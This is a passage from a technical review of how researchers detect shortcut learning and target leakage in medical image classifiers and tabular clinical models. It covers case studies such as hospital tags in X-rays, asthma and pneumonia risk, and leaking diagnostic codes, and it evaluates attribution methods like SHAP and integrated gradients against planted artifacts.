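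Finally, the researchers cropped the X-rays to a box around the lungs and retrained the three best models. Developers often crop images to remove shortcuts in the background. In Leeds, the retrained models did slightly worse than the originals, and XCEPTION NET's error rate on patients with other kinds of pneumonia rose from 40% to 51%. Harkness and colleagues suggest that the original models had benefited from annotations outside the lungs. If so, the annotations helped even at a hospital that had supplied no training data, as DeGrave and colleagues had warned could happen. Erasing only the annotations would test this better, because cropping also removes anatomy and changes the scale of the image. Cropping also leaves in any wires and tubes that cross the chest, and the retrained models' heatmaps still marked these.

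### Hip fractures and the scanner

Shortcuts can also be found without a heatmap. In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) used a network pretrained on everyday photos to convert each of 23,557 hip X-rays from Mount Sinai into 2,048 numbers. When they grouped the X-rays by these numbers, the largest differences were between scanners, not between broken and healthy hips. A model could identify the scanner from the same numbers with an AUC of 1.00, while the fracture model reached only 0.78.

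To test whether the fracture model relied on such differences, the researchers changed the test set instead of the images. They matched each X-ray showing a fracture with the most similar one without a fracture, based on variables in the hospital's records. In the matched set, these variables no longer help predict a fracture, but real signs of a fracture still do.

| Variables used for matching | AUC of the fracture model |
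|---|---|
| None (random selection) | 0.77 |
| Age and sex | 0.76 |
| All patient variables, including weight, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| Patient and hospital variables, including scanner, department and priority of the order | 0.52 |

The model did no better than chance with full matching, which is strong evidence that it had relied on these variables. The method can detect reliance on a variable like the priority of an order, which would be very hard to recognise on a heatmap. But it requires detailed records, and the researchers had to know which variables to match. Matching only on age and sex would have made the model look sound. The result also doesn't show which parts of the X-ray carried the information.

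The design of the model probably encouraged the shortcut. Badgeley and colleagues reduced the 2,048 numbers to ten summary values before predicting fractures, and the scanner was the best predictor of eight of the ten. They also had only 572 X-rays with fractures to train on. They repeated the matching test on a stronger model by Gale and colleagues, which first zooms in on the hip joint and keeps the image at a much higher resolution. Its AUC was 0.99 with or without matching, though they had fewer variables to match on.

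### Surgical markings on skin

Doctors sometimes draw on the skin around a suspicious mole before removing it. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* describes earlier evidence that such markings mislead a network trained to tell harmless moles from melanomas. The network wrongly rated several harmless moles as more dangerous when there were markings next to them, and its specificity (the share of harmless moles it classified correctly) dropped significantly. Comparing marked and unmarked moles can detect this kind of error without a heatmap.

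The melanoma paper kept images with markings because its task was different. Its network had to distinguish early melanomas from invasive ones. Both kinds required surgery, so a marking should reveal less about the label. The paper still acknowledges that doctors may outline thicker, more suspicious melanomas more often.

### Measuring reliance on a patient's sex

For most of these heatmaps, a person had to recognise a suspicious object. That won't work for cues that people can't see, such as a patient's race, which networks can recognise in medical images but experts cannot. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) proposes a statistical alternative called OSCAR and applies it to chest X-rays and brain scans, with the patient's sex as the possible shortcut.

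OSCAR compares three models: the one under test, one trained for the same diagnosis on data balanced by sex, and one trained to predict sex. The procedure is as follows:

1. Compute an attribution for every test image with each model.
2. Divide the images into regions and average the scores in each region.
3. Rank the regions of each image from most to least important.
4. Take the median rank of each region over all the images, which gives one ranking per model.
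5. Measure how closely the rankings of the three models agree.

If the tested model ranks the regions much as the sex predictor does, it may be using sex as a shortcut. The balanced model is necessary because a region can matter for both diagnosis and sex. A partial correlation measures how closely the tested model's ranking agrees with the sex predictor's after controlling for the balanced model's ranking.

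Achara and colleagues report that their measures respond to the strength of the link between sex and diagnosis in the training data and can distinguish local cues from diffuse ones. They acknowledge that the evidence is correlational. Two models can rely on the same region for different reasons, so analysts still need to test the suspected cue by intervening on it. OSCAR also works only if the analyst chooses the attribute in advance and has labels for it. It can confirm a suspicion about sex and locate the regions involved, but it wouldn't discover an unexpected shortcut such as a scanner's inverted colours.

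### What the heatmaps contributed

| Suspected cue | What first pointed to it | Contribution of heatmaps | Further check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital, in pneumonia X-rays | lower performance in Indiana | located the metal token, but in a separate network | changed the rate of pneumonia at each hospital |
| Inverted colours in the emergency department | looking through the images | none | none |
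| Laterality markers, in COVID-19 X-rays | heatmaps, after lower performance on other data | located the markers | swapped the markers |
| Shoulder position, in COVID-19 X-rays | heatmaps, after lower performance on other data | suggested the cue | moved the shoulders |
| Tubes, wires and annotations in the 2024 benchmark | heatmaps | suggested the cues | cropped the images, which removed only some of them |
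| Scanner and other recorded variables, in hip X-rays | grouping the images | none | matched the test set |

Shoulder position is the best example of a cue that researchers first identified from heatmaps and then supported with an intervention. Even in that case, they already knew from the external test that something was wrong. The laterality markers were less of a surprise, because Zech and colleagues had reported the metal tokens two years earlier. In the 2024 benchmark, researchers used heatmaps to identify new suspected cues, but the evidence for these is much weaker.

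These researchers had unusually good reasons to examine their heatmaps closely. They were testing whether the models would work elsewhere, and they had either data from several hospitals or detailed records. A developer with images from only one hospital would see the same bright corner or shoulder in the heatmap, but not the drop in performance that made it suspicious.

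## Audits of tabular prediction models

Attributions are easier to interpret in a table than in an image, where the reader of a heatmap has to work out what the bright patch represents. Every column has a name, such as "age" or "takes lisinopril", so a doctor can judge directly whether a model should use it. A column also means the same thing in every patient's record, so an analyst can combine its attribution scores over thousands of patients without first finding the same object in each image. But many errors in tabular models come from when or why someone filled in a column, which its name doesn't show.

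### Readable models and SHAP summaries

Some tabular models are simple enough to read directly. A generalised additive model for a yes-or-no outcome has the form

log odds of the outcome = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ),

where β₀ is a constant and each fⱼ is a curve that depends on one column. Plotting the p curves shows the whole model. A curve's value of +1 for a patient multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Some versions add terms for pairs of columns, which the analyst can draw as coloured grids.

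Other models, such as those that combine thousands of decision trees, are too complicated to read, so analysts compute SHAP values for their predictions instead. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) introduced a fast way to compute exact SHAP values for tree models. It also includes summary plots with one row per input variable and, in each row, one dot per patient, placed according to that variable's SHAP value for the patient.

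For an additive model with independent columns and curves that average zero, the SHAP value of column j is fⱼ(xⱼ), so the two approaches agree. But the curves are the model itself, so an analyst who redraws one changes the predictions. A SHAP summary only describes a model, and it can blur the effects of columns that interact. In studies, data scientists have misread both kinds of plot.

### Asthma and pneumonia

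*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the best-known audit of a tabular model. It began in the mid-1990s, when a research project trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk ones as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. A less accurate method, which produced readable rules, learned that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying.

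The rule described a real pattern in the data. Pneumonia patients with a history of asthma usually went straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that their risk fell below that of other patients. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the abstract of a 2017 talk, adds that other patients may reach care more slowly. A hospital that followed the rule might have sent asthma patients home, where their risk would be much higher. Testing the model on new patients from the same hospitals would not have exposed the problem, because those patients would have received the same care.

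The project's researchers assumed that the neural networks had also learned that asthma lowered the risk. They knew several ways to fix this, such as removing the asthma column, but they could not tell what similar patterns the networks contained. For example, pregnant women might also have received unusually aggressive treatment. The researchers therefore chose logistic regression for the planned trial. It had learned the same pattern about asthma, but they could correct it by changing one weight.

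The error thus came to light through a readable model, without any attribution method. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model on 14,199 patients from the project, with 46 columns of data. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk. This was only a confirmation, since they knew about the pattern, but the curves also raised new suspicions:

- Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the risk. The researchers suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care, but left this for further investigation.
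- The curve for heart rate had a strange shape between 40 and 120 beats per minute. It turned out that no patient had a recorded rate in this range, apparently because the hospitals had entered normal rates as 0.

The additive model with pair terms was readable and no less accurate than a random forest, which averages many decision trees. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.846 for the random forest.

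Whether the asthma term is a bug depends on the model's purpose. In the slides for a 2022 talk, *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana calls the original model correct for an insurer, who wants to know how many patients will die under the usual care. But it needs repair before a doctor uses it to decide who gets that care. An intervention check, which changes the asthma entry in a patient's record, shows that the model uses the entry but can't settle whether that use is a bug. Finding out how asthma patients fare without intensive care would require withholding the treatment.

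### Target leakage

Target leakage occurs when a training column carries information about the outcome that would not be available when a prediction is needed. The asthma column was not a case of leakage, because the hospital had that information when it needed a prediction.

Suppose a clinic wants to predict who will be diagnosed with high blood pressure within a year. It has records of 1,000 past patients, and doctors diagnosed 100 of them during the year. A programmer exports the records at the end of the year, including a column for a drug that doctors prescribe after the diagnosis. By then, 90 of the 100 diagnosed patients take the drug, and 9 of the other 900 take it for a different condition.

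A model that predicts high blood pressure for everyone on the drug finds 90 of the 100 cases with only 9 false positives. At the start of a new year, however, no patient has yet received the drug for a diagnosis they will get later. If 1% of patients take it for the other condition, the model will flag about 10 of 1,000 patients, and probably only one of them will develop high blood pressure.

The leak is easy to see in the attributions. The odds of the diagnosis are 90 to 9 with the drug and 10 to 891 without it, so the drug multiplies the odds by 891, which adds 6.79 to the log odds. For comparison, suppose half the patients have a family history of high blood pressure, which doubles the odds and adds 0.69 to the log odds. The table below uses the SHAP formula for a linear model (coefficient times the difference from the average) and treats the columns as independent. The last row is for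 a clinic with five such drugs, each in its own column, where each patient on treatment takes only one.

| Column | Score for a patient with a "yes" | Score for a patient with a "no" | Average size of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family history | +0.35 | −0.35 | 0.35 |
| Drug, as a single column | +6.12 | −0.67 | 1.21 |
| Each of five drug columns | +6.66 | −0.13 | 0.26 |

The drug dominates the ranking when it is a single column. If that column is split into five, one for each drug, every drug ranks below family history, although the drugs affect the predictions as much as before. A summary plot with a dot for every patient would still show the problem, since about 20 dots for each drug would sit far to the right. Lundberg and colleagues recommend such plots partly because an average conflates the size of an effect with the number of people it concerns.

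Correlated columns also complicate repairs. Caruana and colleagues warn that adding or removing a column and retraining can change the curves of the remaining columns. If the clinic removed only the top-ranked drug, the model would still have the other four.

### Leaks in published clinical models

Chiavegatto Filho, Batista and dos Santos (2021), in *Data Leakage in Health Outcomes Prediction With Machine Learning*, found nearly the same problem in a published model. The model predicted new cases of hypertension (high blood pressure) in the following year with an AUC of 0.870. Five of its six most important variables were common drugs for hypertension, including lisinopril and losartan. The model could therefore score well by identifying patients who already had hypertension but whose records lacked the diagnosis.

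In this case, the ranking revealed the leak, even though it was spread over five columns. But the model's developers had published the ranking in an appendix, and in the article they discussed demographic features, chronic diseases and mental illness. The problem went unnoticed until outside readers recognised the drugs. Nobody reported the AUC without the drugs, so the size of the error is unknown.

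Chiavegatto Filho and colleagues set up a second example themselves to measure the effect of a leak. They predicted which COVID-19 patients would enter intensive care, and included a column for mechanical ventilation, which usually starts only after admission to intensive care. Removing this column lowered the AUC from 0.76 to 0.64 and precision, the share of predicted admissions that were correct, from 0.49 to 0.17.

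A larger audit, *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* (Ramadan, Liu and colleagues, December 2025), examined MIMIC, a public database of patient records from a Boston hospital. MIMIC's diagnostic codes are final only after a patient leaves the hospital or dies. The researchers trained three kinds of model on data from 180,640 patients to predict death in hospital from these codes alone. The AUCs ranged from 0.971 to 0.976, higher than those of published models that also had access to the rest of the record.

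The most important codes made the reason obvious. In the logistic regression, cardiac arrest multiplied the odds of death by about 220, brain death by 113 and palliative care by 98. Palliative care and do-not-resuscitate status were among the top four codes in both tree-based models. These rankings came from the models' standard importance measures, not SHAP.

Ramadan and colleagues chose the codes because they already suspected a leak, so their rankings only confirmed that suspicion. They also read published studies to find out how common it was to use such codes. Of 92 studies that used MIMIC to predict an outcome of the same hospital stay, 37 included diagnostic codes, although staff assign these codes after discharge, according to the database's documentation.

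*A leakage-controlled and SHAP driven machine learning framework* (2026) describes a model that classifies children's respiratory diseases. A column called RS had unusually high SHAP scores because it contained phrases such as "wheeze present". The researchers treated this as leakage and removed the column. That may have been a reasonable precaution, but a doctor can hear a wheeze before making a diagnosis, so whether the column leaked depends on when the model is meant to run. The researchers also caution that SHAP can't rule out other leaks.

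Researchers may also find and correct a leak before using SHAP. *SHAP-based interpretable machine learning for Parkinson's disease severity prediction* (2025) initially defined severe disease partly by scores on a clinical rating scale that also served as features. The researchers replaced this definition before running the SHAP analysis and do not credit SHAP with finding the error.

### Leaks that look plausible

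Brain death is easy to recognise as a leak. Acute respiratory failure, which also ranked near the top in the tree-based models of Ramadan and colleagues, is harder to judge because any doctor would expect it to raise the risk of death. If the patient arrived with it, the model can legitimately use it. If it developed on the last day, the model is using information that wasn't available at the time of prediction, but the column name is the same in both cases. Some codes, such as diabetes, usually describe conditions that doctors knew about from earlier visits.

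Other highly ranked columns have no obvious interpretation. One of the tree-based models ranked a superficial injury to the cornea 17th. Ramadan and colleagues suggest that doctors record such minor injuries mainly when a patient is stable, but this is a guess.

Treatments are often ambiguous too. In *Time-Updated Prognostic Modeling in ICU Patients with Documented Coma or Unresponsiveness* (2026), the level of respiratory support dominated the SHAP scores of a model that predicted death. Doctors give more support to sicker patients, so the column may be a legitimate sign of severity, or it may partly record decisions that doctors made as the patient was dying. To test for leakage, the researchers shuffled the outcomes at random and repeated the evaluation. The AUC of one of their models dropped to 0.548, close to chance, which they took as evidence against systematic leakage. Shuffling can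 expose some mistakes in the evaluation code, but it breaks the link between the outcome and every column, including a leaking one, so the AUC would drop whether or not there was target leakage.

Changing the time window is a better check. *Explainable temporal machine learning of multimorbidity trajectories after acute myocardial infarction* (2026) used models based on diagnoses from the year before a heart attack, and also trained and tested them without the final seven days, when a doctor might already have recorded early signs of the attack. A large drop in performance would suggest that the last week's entries contained much of the predictive information.

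### The swapped operating rooms

A model can also develop a bug after deployment, for example when someone changes how a hospital's software fills in a column. Lundberg and colleagues tested whether SHAP could detect such bugs, using data from 147,000 hospital procedures. Their model used 2,185 features to predict how long each procedure would take. They trained it on the first year of data and used the next three years to simulate deployment.

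They used SHAP to explain the prediction's error instead of the prediction itself. Suppose the model predicts 100 minutes without the operating room as an input and 110 minutes with it. If the procedure takes 120 minutes, adding the room reduces the squared error from 400 to 100, so the room contributes −300. If the procedure takes 90 minutes, the squared error rises from 100 to 400 and the room contributes +300. As with predictions, SHAP averages these changes over all orders in which the features can be added. A feature whose contribution rises over time has become less useful or even harmful.

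Two-thirds of the way through the data, the researchers swapped the labels of operating rooms 6 and 13. The swap was not apparent in the model's overall error, but the contribution of the room 6 feature clearly changed at that point. The swap could have had little effect on overall error if the two rooms handled few of the procedures. For instance, if they handled 4% of them and the swap raised their error by a tenth, the overall error would rise by only about 0.4%.

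The researchers knew where to look for the swapped rooms, but the same method also led to two discoveries. A spike in the error from the general anaesthesia feature came from a temporary, previously unnoticed configuration fault in the hospital's record system. The atrial fibrillation (irregular heartbeat) feature gradually went from helpful to harmful because new technology and staffing had changed how long one treatment for the condition took.

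These results are promising, but they come from one hospital dataset and three selected plots. With 2,185 features, some plots will change by chance, and Lundberg and colleagues do not report how many false alarms a hospital would have to investigate. The method also requires the true outcome. A hospital learns the length of an operation within hours, but it may wait years for data on a patient's survival. The method also wouldn't expose target leakage in historical data, because a leaking column consistently lowers the error and so looks like an excellent feature.

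### How common leakage is

Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, collected 22 papers that had reported leakage in 17 scientific fields, affecting 294 studies. They define leakage as any spurious link between the features and the outcome that arises from how researchers collected, sampled or processed the data, which is broader than target leakage. They call 294 a lower bound because most of the 22 papers examined only the text of the studies, not the code or data.

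Princeton University's running list, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648 studies affected by leakage in 30 fields by May 2024. A related post, *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, suggests that even a total of about 650 is a vast underestimate. Medical fields dominate the list, but the Princeton team suspects this is because medical researchers check each other's work more carefully.

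Only 7 of the 41 entries on the list mention features the model should not have had, the category that includes target leakage. Most of the others concern mistakes in separating training data from test data, processing the data or choosing the sample. But the entries vary greatly in size, and one of the seven, a review of legal research, found problems, including improper features, in 156 of 171 studies.

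Kapoor and Narayanan also reran studies that predicted civil wars. Four papers had claimed that complex models clearly outperformed logistic regression, and all four claims failed once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the leakage. In one paper, the features included proxies for civil war, which led to near-perfect accuracy, according to the 2022 preprint of their study. A feature ranking might have exposed those proxies. In the other three, the researchers had filled in missing values incorrectly, for example by using the training and test data together. Kapoor and Narayanan found these errors by examining the code and data, and say that nobody could have found them from the papers alone. They propose that researchers answer 21 questions about possible leaks before publishing, including why each feature is legitimate.

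### Duplicated and badly split records

A feature ranking does not help detect a test set contaminated by training data when the columns themselves are legitimate. Suppose a patient has two hospital stays, one in the training data and the other in the test data. A flexible model can identify the patient from an unusual combination of age, weight and blood values, and repeat the outcome it learned. SHAP will then give high scores to age, weight and blood values, just as it might for a sound model.

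Kapoor and Narayanan cite a study of tissue images in which the same patients supplied both training and test images. The study claimed that its model could predict gene mutations in new patients, but did not test it on any. Duplicate rows cause the same error, as does oversampling before the data is split, because it adds copies or near-copies of rare cases.

To detect such a leak, an analyst can remove the duplicates, put all of each patient's records in either the training or the test data, and retrain the model. If the AUC falls sharply, the original score probably depended on recognising patients, even if the feature ranking stays the same.

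## Experiments with planted image artifacts: does the heatmap mark them?

Researchers who plant an artifact to test attribution methods usually work in three steps:

1. They add an artifact, such as a watermark, to the training images of one class.
2. They train a model and check that it relies on the artifact.
3. They compute heatmaps and measure how much of the attribution falls on the artifact.

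Another test, which needs no planted artifact, is to delete the features with the highest scores and measure how far the output falls, but the results can mislead. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that detects security flaws in computer code. Deleting the fifth of the words that the gradient method ranked highest lowered the model's score from 100% to 28%, but deleting a random fifth lowered it to 12%. Deletion leaves garbled code unlike the training data, so the output can change for reasons that have little to do with the missing words' importance. Deletion can also make an important feature look useless when either of two features is enough for the answer, because removing only one changes nothing.

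Planted artifacts avoid these problems, but the second step is harder than it looks because a model may use only part of the artifact or combine it with other features.

### Birds on sky and dogs on bamboo

In 2020, Adebayo and colleagues used about 10,000 photos of birds and dogs. They placed all the birds on sky backgrounds and all the dogs on a bamboo forest, then trained a small convolutional network on the edited images. To check that the network had learned to use the background, they showed it backgrounds without animals. It predicted the animal paired with the background 97% of the time.

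They then used 15 attribution methods to compute heatmaps for 190 images and compared the heatmaps with two benchmarks. The strict benchmark gives all the attribution to the background. The relaxed benchmark weights the strict one by the heatmap of the same background without an animal. They measured the match by structural similarity, which compares the brightness, contrast and patterns of two pictures. A score of 1 means the pictures are identical, and random noise scored almost exactly 0.

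| Method | Similarity to relaxed benchmark | Similarity to strict benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| VarGrad (variance of the gradients over noisy copies) | 0.98 | 0.08 |
| SmoothGrad, with squared scores | 0.89 | 0.06 |
| LIME | 0.88 | 0.59 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Gradient | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| KernelSHAP (SHAP estimated from altered copies) | 0.78 | 0.58 |

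All 15 methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98 on the relaxed benchmark, and Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the methods can identify a spurious background. The strict scores support this conclusion for some methods more than others. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, but VarGrad, which had the highest relaxed score, scored close to 0.

The relaxed benchmark is probably too easy. It is based on a heatmap of the background, so it mostly measures whether that heatmap stays the same when an animal is added. A method that leaves most of the background dark in both cases could score very well. The strict benchmark may be too hard, since it requires the whole background to be bright, while a model could recognise the sky from a few patches.

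### Mislabelled images, reset weights and unfamiliar inputs

The same study tested three other bugs, with less success. To test for mislabelled training data, the researchers swapped the labels of 10% of the bird and dog photos. The network still reached 88% accuracy on the test set. They compared its heatmaps of mislabelled photos with those from a network trained on the correct labels. Similarity ranged from 0.73 to 0.99 across the methods, so a developer with only the defective network would have seen nothing unusual.

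Another technique, which ranks training images by their influence on the model, looked more promising. In a test with 50 examples, a reviewer would have had to check an average of 11% of the training set to find a mislabelled image. Adebayo and colleagues caution that the technique needs much more testing.

To test for defective parameters, researchers reset the weights of VGG-16, a network trained on ImageNet, one layer at a time, starting with the highest, nearest the output. The heatmaps from guided backpropagation, one variant of LRP and several related methods barely changed when the higher layers were reset, so these methods can't show a defect in those layers. A developer would probably notice the bug anyway, because it also lowers the model's accuracy.

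The test with reset weights follows *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), in which Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues compared some heatmaps to edge detection, which can outline an object without a trained model. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), Yona and Greenfeld object that some of the 2018 conclusions may result from the tasks rather than the attribution methods. However, Adebayo and colleagues cite a mathematical proof by other researchers that supports their 2020 result for methods of this type.

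The last bug was an unfamiliar input. The researchers gave pictures of clothes to networks trained on handwritten digits, on birds and dogs, or on ImageNet, and compared the heatmaps with those from a network trained on clothes. With the gradient method, the heatmaps from the digit network and the clothes network had a similarity of 0.70 and would look similar to a person, but the correlation between their rankings of the pixels was only 0.001.

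### A stricter ground truth

*Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) challenges the bird and dog experiment. Zhou, Booth and colleagues trained a model on the same data and found it highly accurate on the background alone, the animal alone and both together. The 97% accuracy on empty backgrounds therefore shows that the network could answer from the background alone, but not that it ignored the animal. A heatmap that marks the dog may be correct, although the strict benchmark penalises it. Cutting out the dog also leaves a dog-shaped hole in the background, which could reveal the answer.

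This objection weakens the exact similarity scores more than the general finding. The network could clearly use the background, and most methods gave the background some of the attribution.

Zhou and colleagues avoid the problem by making the original content of the photos useless. In a task with two classes, each image keeps its label with probability r and otherwise gets the opposite label. Without the artifact, no model can have an expected accuracy above

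p* = max(r, 1 − r).

With r = 0.5, each image's new label is random, so nothing in the original photo can predict it. The researchers add the artifact only to images whose new label is positive. A model with 95% accuracy must be using the artifact, since guessing would almost never get 190 of 200 test images right.

They also define where the attribution should fall. The effective region of an artifact is the set of pixels it changes, and the joint effective region is the union of these sets for all the artifacts in the experiment. Suppose positive images have a watermark at the top and negative images have one at the bottom. A model could recognise a negative image by the missing watermark at the top, so a heatmap that marks the empty top edge would be correct. The joint effective region includes both edges.

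The share of the attribution inside a region F is

Attr%(F) = (Σ |sᵢ| over the pixels in F) / (Σ |sᵢ| over all pixels),

where sᵢ is the score of pixel i. If the absolute scores add up to 50, with 20 of that inside the region, Attr% is 40%. A random heatmap would also average 40% if the region covered 40% of the image, so the figure means little without the size of the region. For a near-perfect model with r = 0.5, Attr% should be close to 100% whatever the size, because the rest of the image carries no information about the label.

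### Five artifacts in bird photos

Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks, each to distinguish two similar bird species with random labels and one of five artifacts:

- blurring around the edges of the photo
- dimming towards the centre
- a vertical stripe with shifted colours
- a vertical stripe in which random colours replace some of the pixels
- a watermark with "IMG" and four digits, at a random position inside a rectangle

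The researchers analysed only the 70 networks with a test accuracy above 95%. They tested the gradient method, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP. None consistently placed close to 100% of its attribution on the relevant regions. SHAP did best, with an average of 69% on regions that covered 40% of the image, so the average pixel inside the region scored about 3.3 times as much as one outside. This is a useful signal, but 31% of the attribution still fell on pixels that had nothing to do with the label.

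The results depended strongly on the artifact. The methods often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the network checks for a watermark and outputs "negative" by default if it detects none. LIME has the added problem that hiding part of a photo can remove a watermark but can't create one. As with the missing horse tag, a heatmap of a negative image could easily mislead a reviewer about the reason for the output.

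Zhou and colleagues also checked whether attribution to the artifact rose during training, as the networks came to rely on it. It rose most consistently for SHAP on watermarks. For the other combinations of method and artifact, the trend was weak or noisy. A similar test by He and colleagues gives a more favourable example for the gradient method. As a network learned to respond to a planted trigger, the share of the trigger that the gradient method marked rose with the network's response (a correlation of 0.979, compared with 0.607 for LIME). This is a single example, so it does little to offset Zhou and colleagues' results.

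Another 100 networks were trained on fainter or more visible versions of the artifacts. SHAP marked watermarks better when the text was larger, while the other combinations of method and artifact showed no consistent trend. This is inconvenient because reviewers most need help with artifacts they would overlook in the photo.

Finally, Zhou and colleagues raised r in steps from 0.5 to 1, so that the birds again helped to predict the label. They calculated how much credit the artifact should receive by averaging over the orders in which a model could gain access to the two kinds of information, as SHAP does. Take r = 0.7 and a perfect model:

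| Information added | Gain in accuracy if added first | Gain if added second | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artifact | 50 points (50% to 100%) | 30 points (70% to 100%) | 40 points |
| Bird | 20 points (50% to 70%) | 0 points (100% to 100%) | 10 points |

The artifact accounts for 40 of the 50 points, or 80%. In general, its share should be at least 1.5 − r. SHAP followed the expected decline for watermarks, but the gradient method followed it only in images that had the watermark. Neither method followed it for the other artifacts. This standard is somewhat loose because it divides up a model's accuracy, whereas a heatmap explains the output for one image. That looseness does not explain the low scores at r = 0.5, where only the artifact could improve accuracy.

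### Planted artifacts in chest X-rays

Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023), in *Right for the Wrong Reason*, used more realistic artifacts. They trained networks to detect an enlarged heart in chest X-rays and added one of three artifacts to 0, 20, 50, 80 or 100% of the positive images: a hospital tag in the lower left corner, bright vertical lines like those that foreign material in the scanner can cause, or a slanted dark area at the bottom. The test images contained the artifact in the same proportion, so the networks' AUC rose as that proportion increased and almost reached 1 at 100%.

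The researchers analysed only X-rays for which adding or removing the artifact reversed the prediction. This confirms reliance for each image, which is more direct than testing a network on backgrounds alone. They used two measures:

- Confounder sensitivity is the share of the artifact's pixels that are among the 10% of pixels with the highest scores. It should be 0 when the training data contained no artifacts and rise as the network comes to rely on them.
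- Normalised cross-correlation measures how similar the heatmaps of an X-ray are with and without the artifact. It should be low when the artifact changes the prediction.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Attri-Net | best balance across the three artifacts, and the only method that marked the bright lines in a way people could interpret |
| SHAP | excellent on the tag, poor on the bright lines |
| LIME | behind SHAP overall |
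| Gifsplanation, which generates a version of the X-ray that would change the prediction | behind SHAP overall |
| Grad-CAM | poor |
| Guided backpropagation | poor, with similar sensitivity whether or not the network relied on the artifact |

Attri-Net is a classifier that first produces a map for each disease and then bases its prediction on these maps. It does not explain existing networks, so a hospital that already has an ordinary network would have to replace it with Attri-Net to benefit. For ordinary networks, Sun and colleagues recommend SHAP.

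Their version of SHAP scores patches of the image, and they suggest it did well on the tag because a single patch can cover the tag. A long, thin line is harder to cover with one patch, so a SHAP heatmap without a suspicious bright patch is weak evidence that the network ignores such lines.

The sensitivity measure also depends on the artifact's size. If an artifact covers a fifth of the image, at most half of its pixels can be in the top 10%, so even a perfect heatmap would score no higher than 0.5. The measure also assumes that the network uses the whole artifact, which may not be true. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) planted objects at the centre and the edge of each image, and a network reached 100% accuracy using only those at the edge. A correct heatmap would leave the centre dark, but a measure of coverage would count this as a miss. Attr% doesn't have this problem,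 because it doesn't require the attribution to fill the region.

Zhang and colleagues set a network's weights by hand instead of training it, so an attribution method's failure can't be blamed on an unknown shortcut. One of their networks counts the pixels of each colour in an image and outputs the most common colour, so every coloured pixel matters equally. The attribution methods still disagreed. DeepSHAP, a fast approximation of SHAP for neural networks, marked the right pixels but gave some of them positive scores and neighbouring pixels of a similar colour negative scores. The researchers acknowledge that passing this test wouldn't show that a method works on trained networks.

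### Shortcuts that combine several objects

A real model might use one cue only when another is present. In *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2021) tested such cases with small black images that contained a white letter (A or B), a large box, a small box or some combination of these. They chose the labels so that a network had to learn a particular rule, and confirmed that its accuracy was at least 90% on every combination of objects. Their main measure was the same as Attr%, and they counted a heatmap as successful if more than half of the attribution fell on the relevant objects.

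When the rule depended on a single object, most methods passed this threshold on average. The exceptions were the gradient method, SmoothGrad, guided backpropagation and the closely related DeConvNet. All the methods did worse when irrelevant objects were also in the image. Only one version of DeepLIFT, which compares the network's internal activity with its activity for a reference image, succeeded with every such combination.

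More complex rules caused more failures. Integrated gradients, LRP and DeepLIFT only narrowly passed on average, while Grad-CAM and DeepSHAP fell further. In one task, the network followed this rule:

- If the large box is present, answer 1 if the small box is also present and 0 if it isn't.
- If the large box is absent, answer 0 for the letter A and 1 for B.

Some images had the large box and the letter B but no small box. The answer for these images would be 0 with any letter, so Kim and colleagues expected the attribution to fall on the large box. Thirteen of the 15 methods and variants had their lowest score on these images, and most gave more attribution to the letter than to the box.

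This ground truth is debatable, because the letter would matter if the box were absent, and some methods are designed to account for that. Suppose the network's output is 0.5 for an empty image. If SHAP adds the letter first, the output rises from 0.5 to 1, and if it adds the letter after the box, the output stays at 0, so the letter's average contribution is +0.25. The box lowers the output by 0.5 if added first and by 1 if added second, so its average contribution is −0.75. By magnitude, an exact SHAP calculation would give a quarter of the attribution to the letter and three quarters to the box, so the difference in definitions can't explain why so many methods favoured the letter.

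Heatmaps from different networks looked alike. Integrated gradients, one of the best methods in this experiment, highlighted essentially every object under every rule, so a reviewer couldn't have told which rule a network followed. The methods' performance fell again when Kim and colleagues replaced the black background with photos of baseball stadiums. In the worst cases, every method then scored far below the threshold, even for rules that depended on one object. For larger networks, the methods' performance showed the same drop from simple to complex rules.

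### Do the rankings agree?

| Method | Adebayo and colleagues (2020) | Zhou and colleagues | Sun and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | lowest relaxed score | best | best for ordinary networks | good on simple rules, weaker on complex ones |
| Integrated gradients | highest strict score | not tested | not tested | among the best |
| LIME | third-highest relaxed score | behind SHAP | behind SHAP | not tested |
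| Grad-CAM | not tested | behind SHAP | poor | good on simple rules, weaker on complex ones |
| Gradient | middling | behind SHAP | not tested | poor |
| Guided backpropagation | middling, and barely affected by reset higher layers | not tested | poor | poor |

The results agree most clearly on guided backpropagation, which did badly in most of these tests. Integrated gradients did well in both experiments that included it, though neither used a small, realistic artifact such as a hospital tag.

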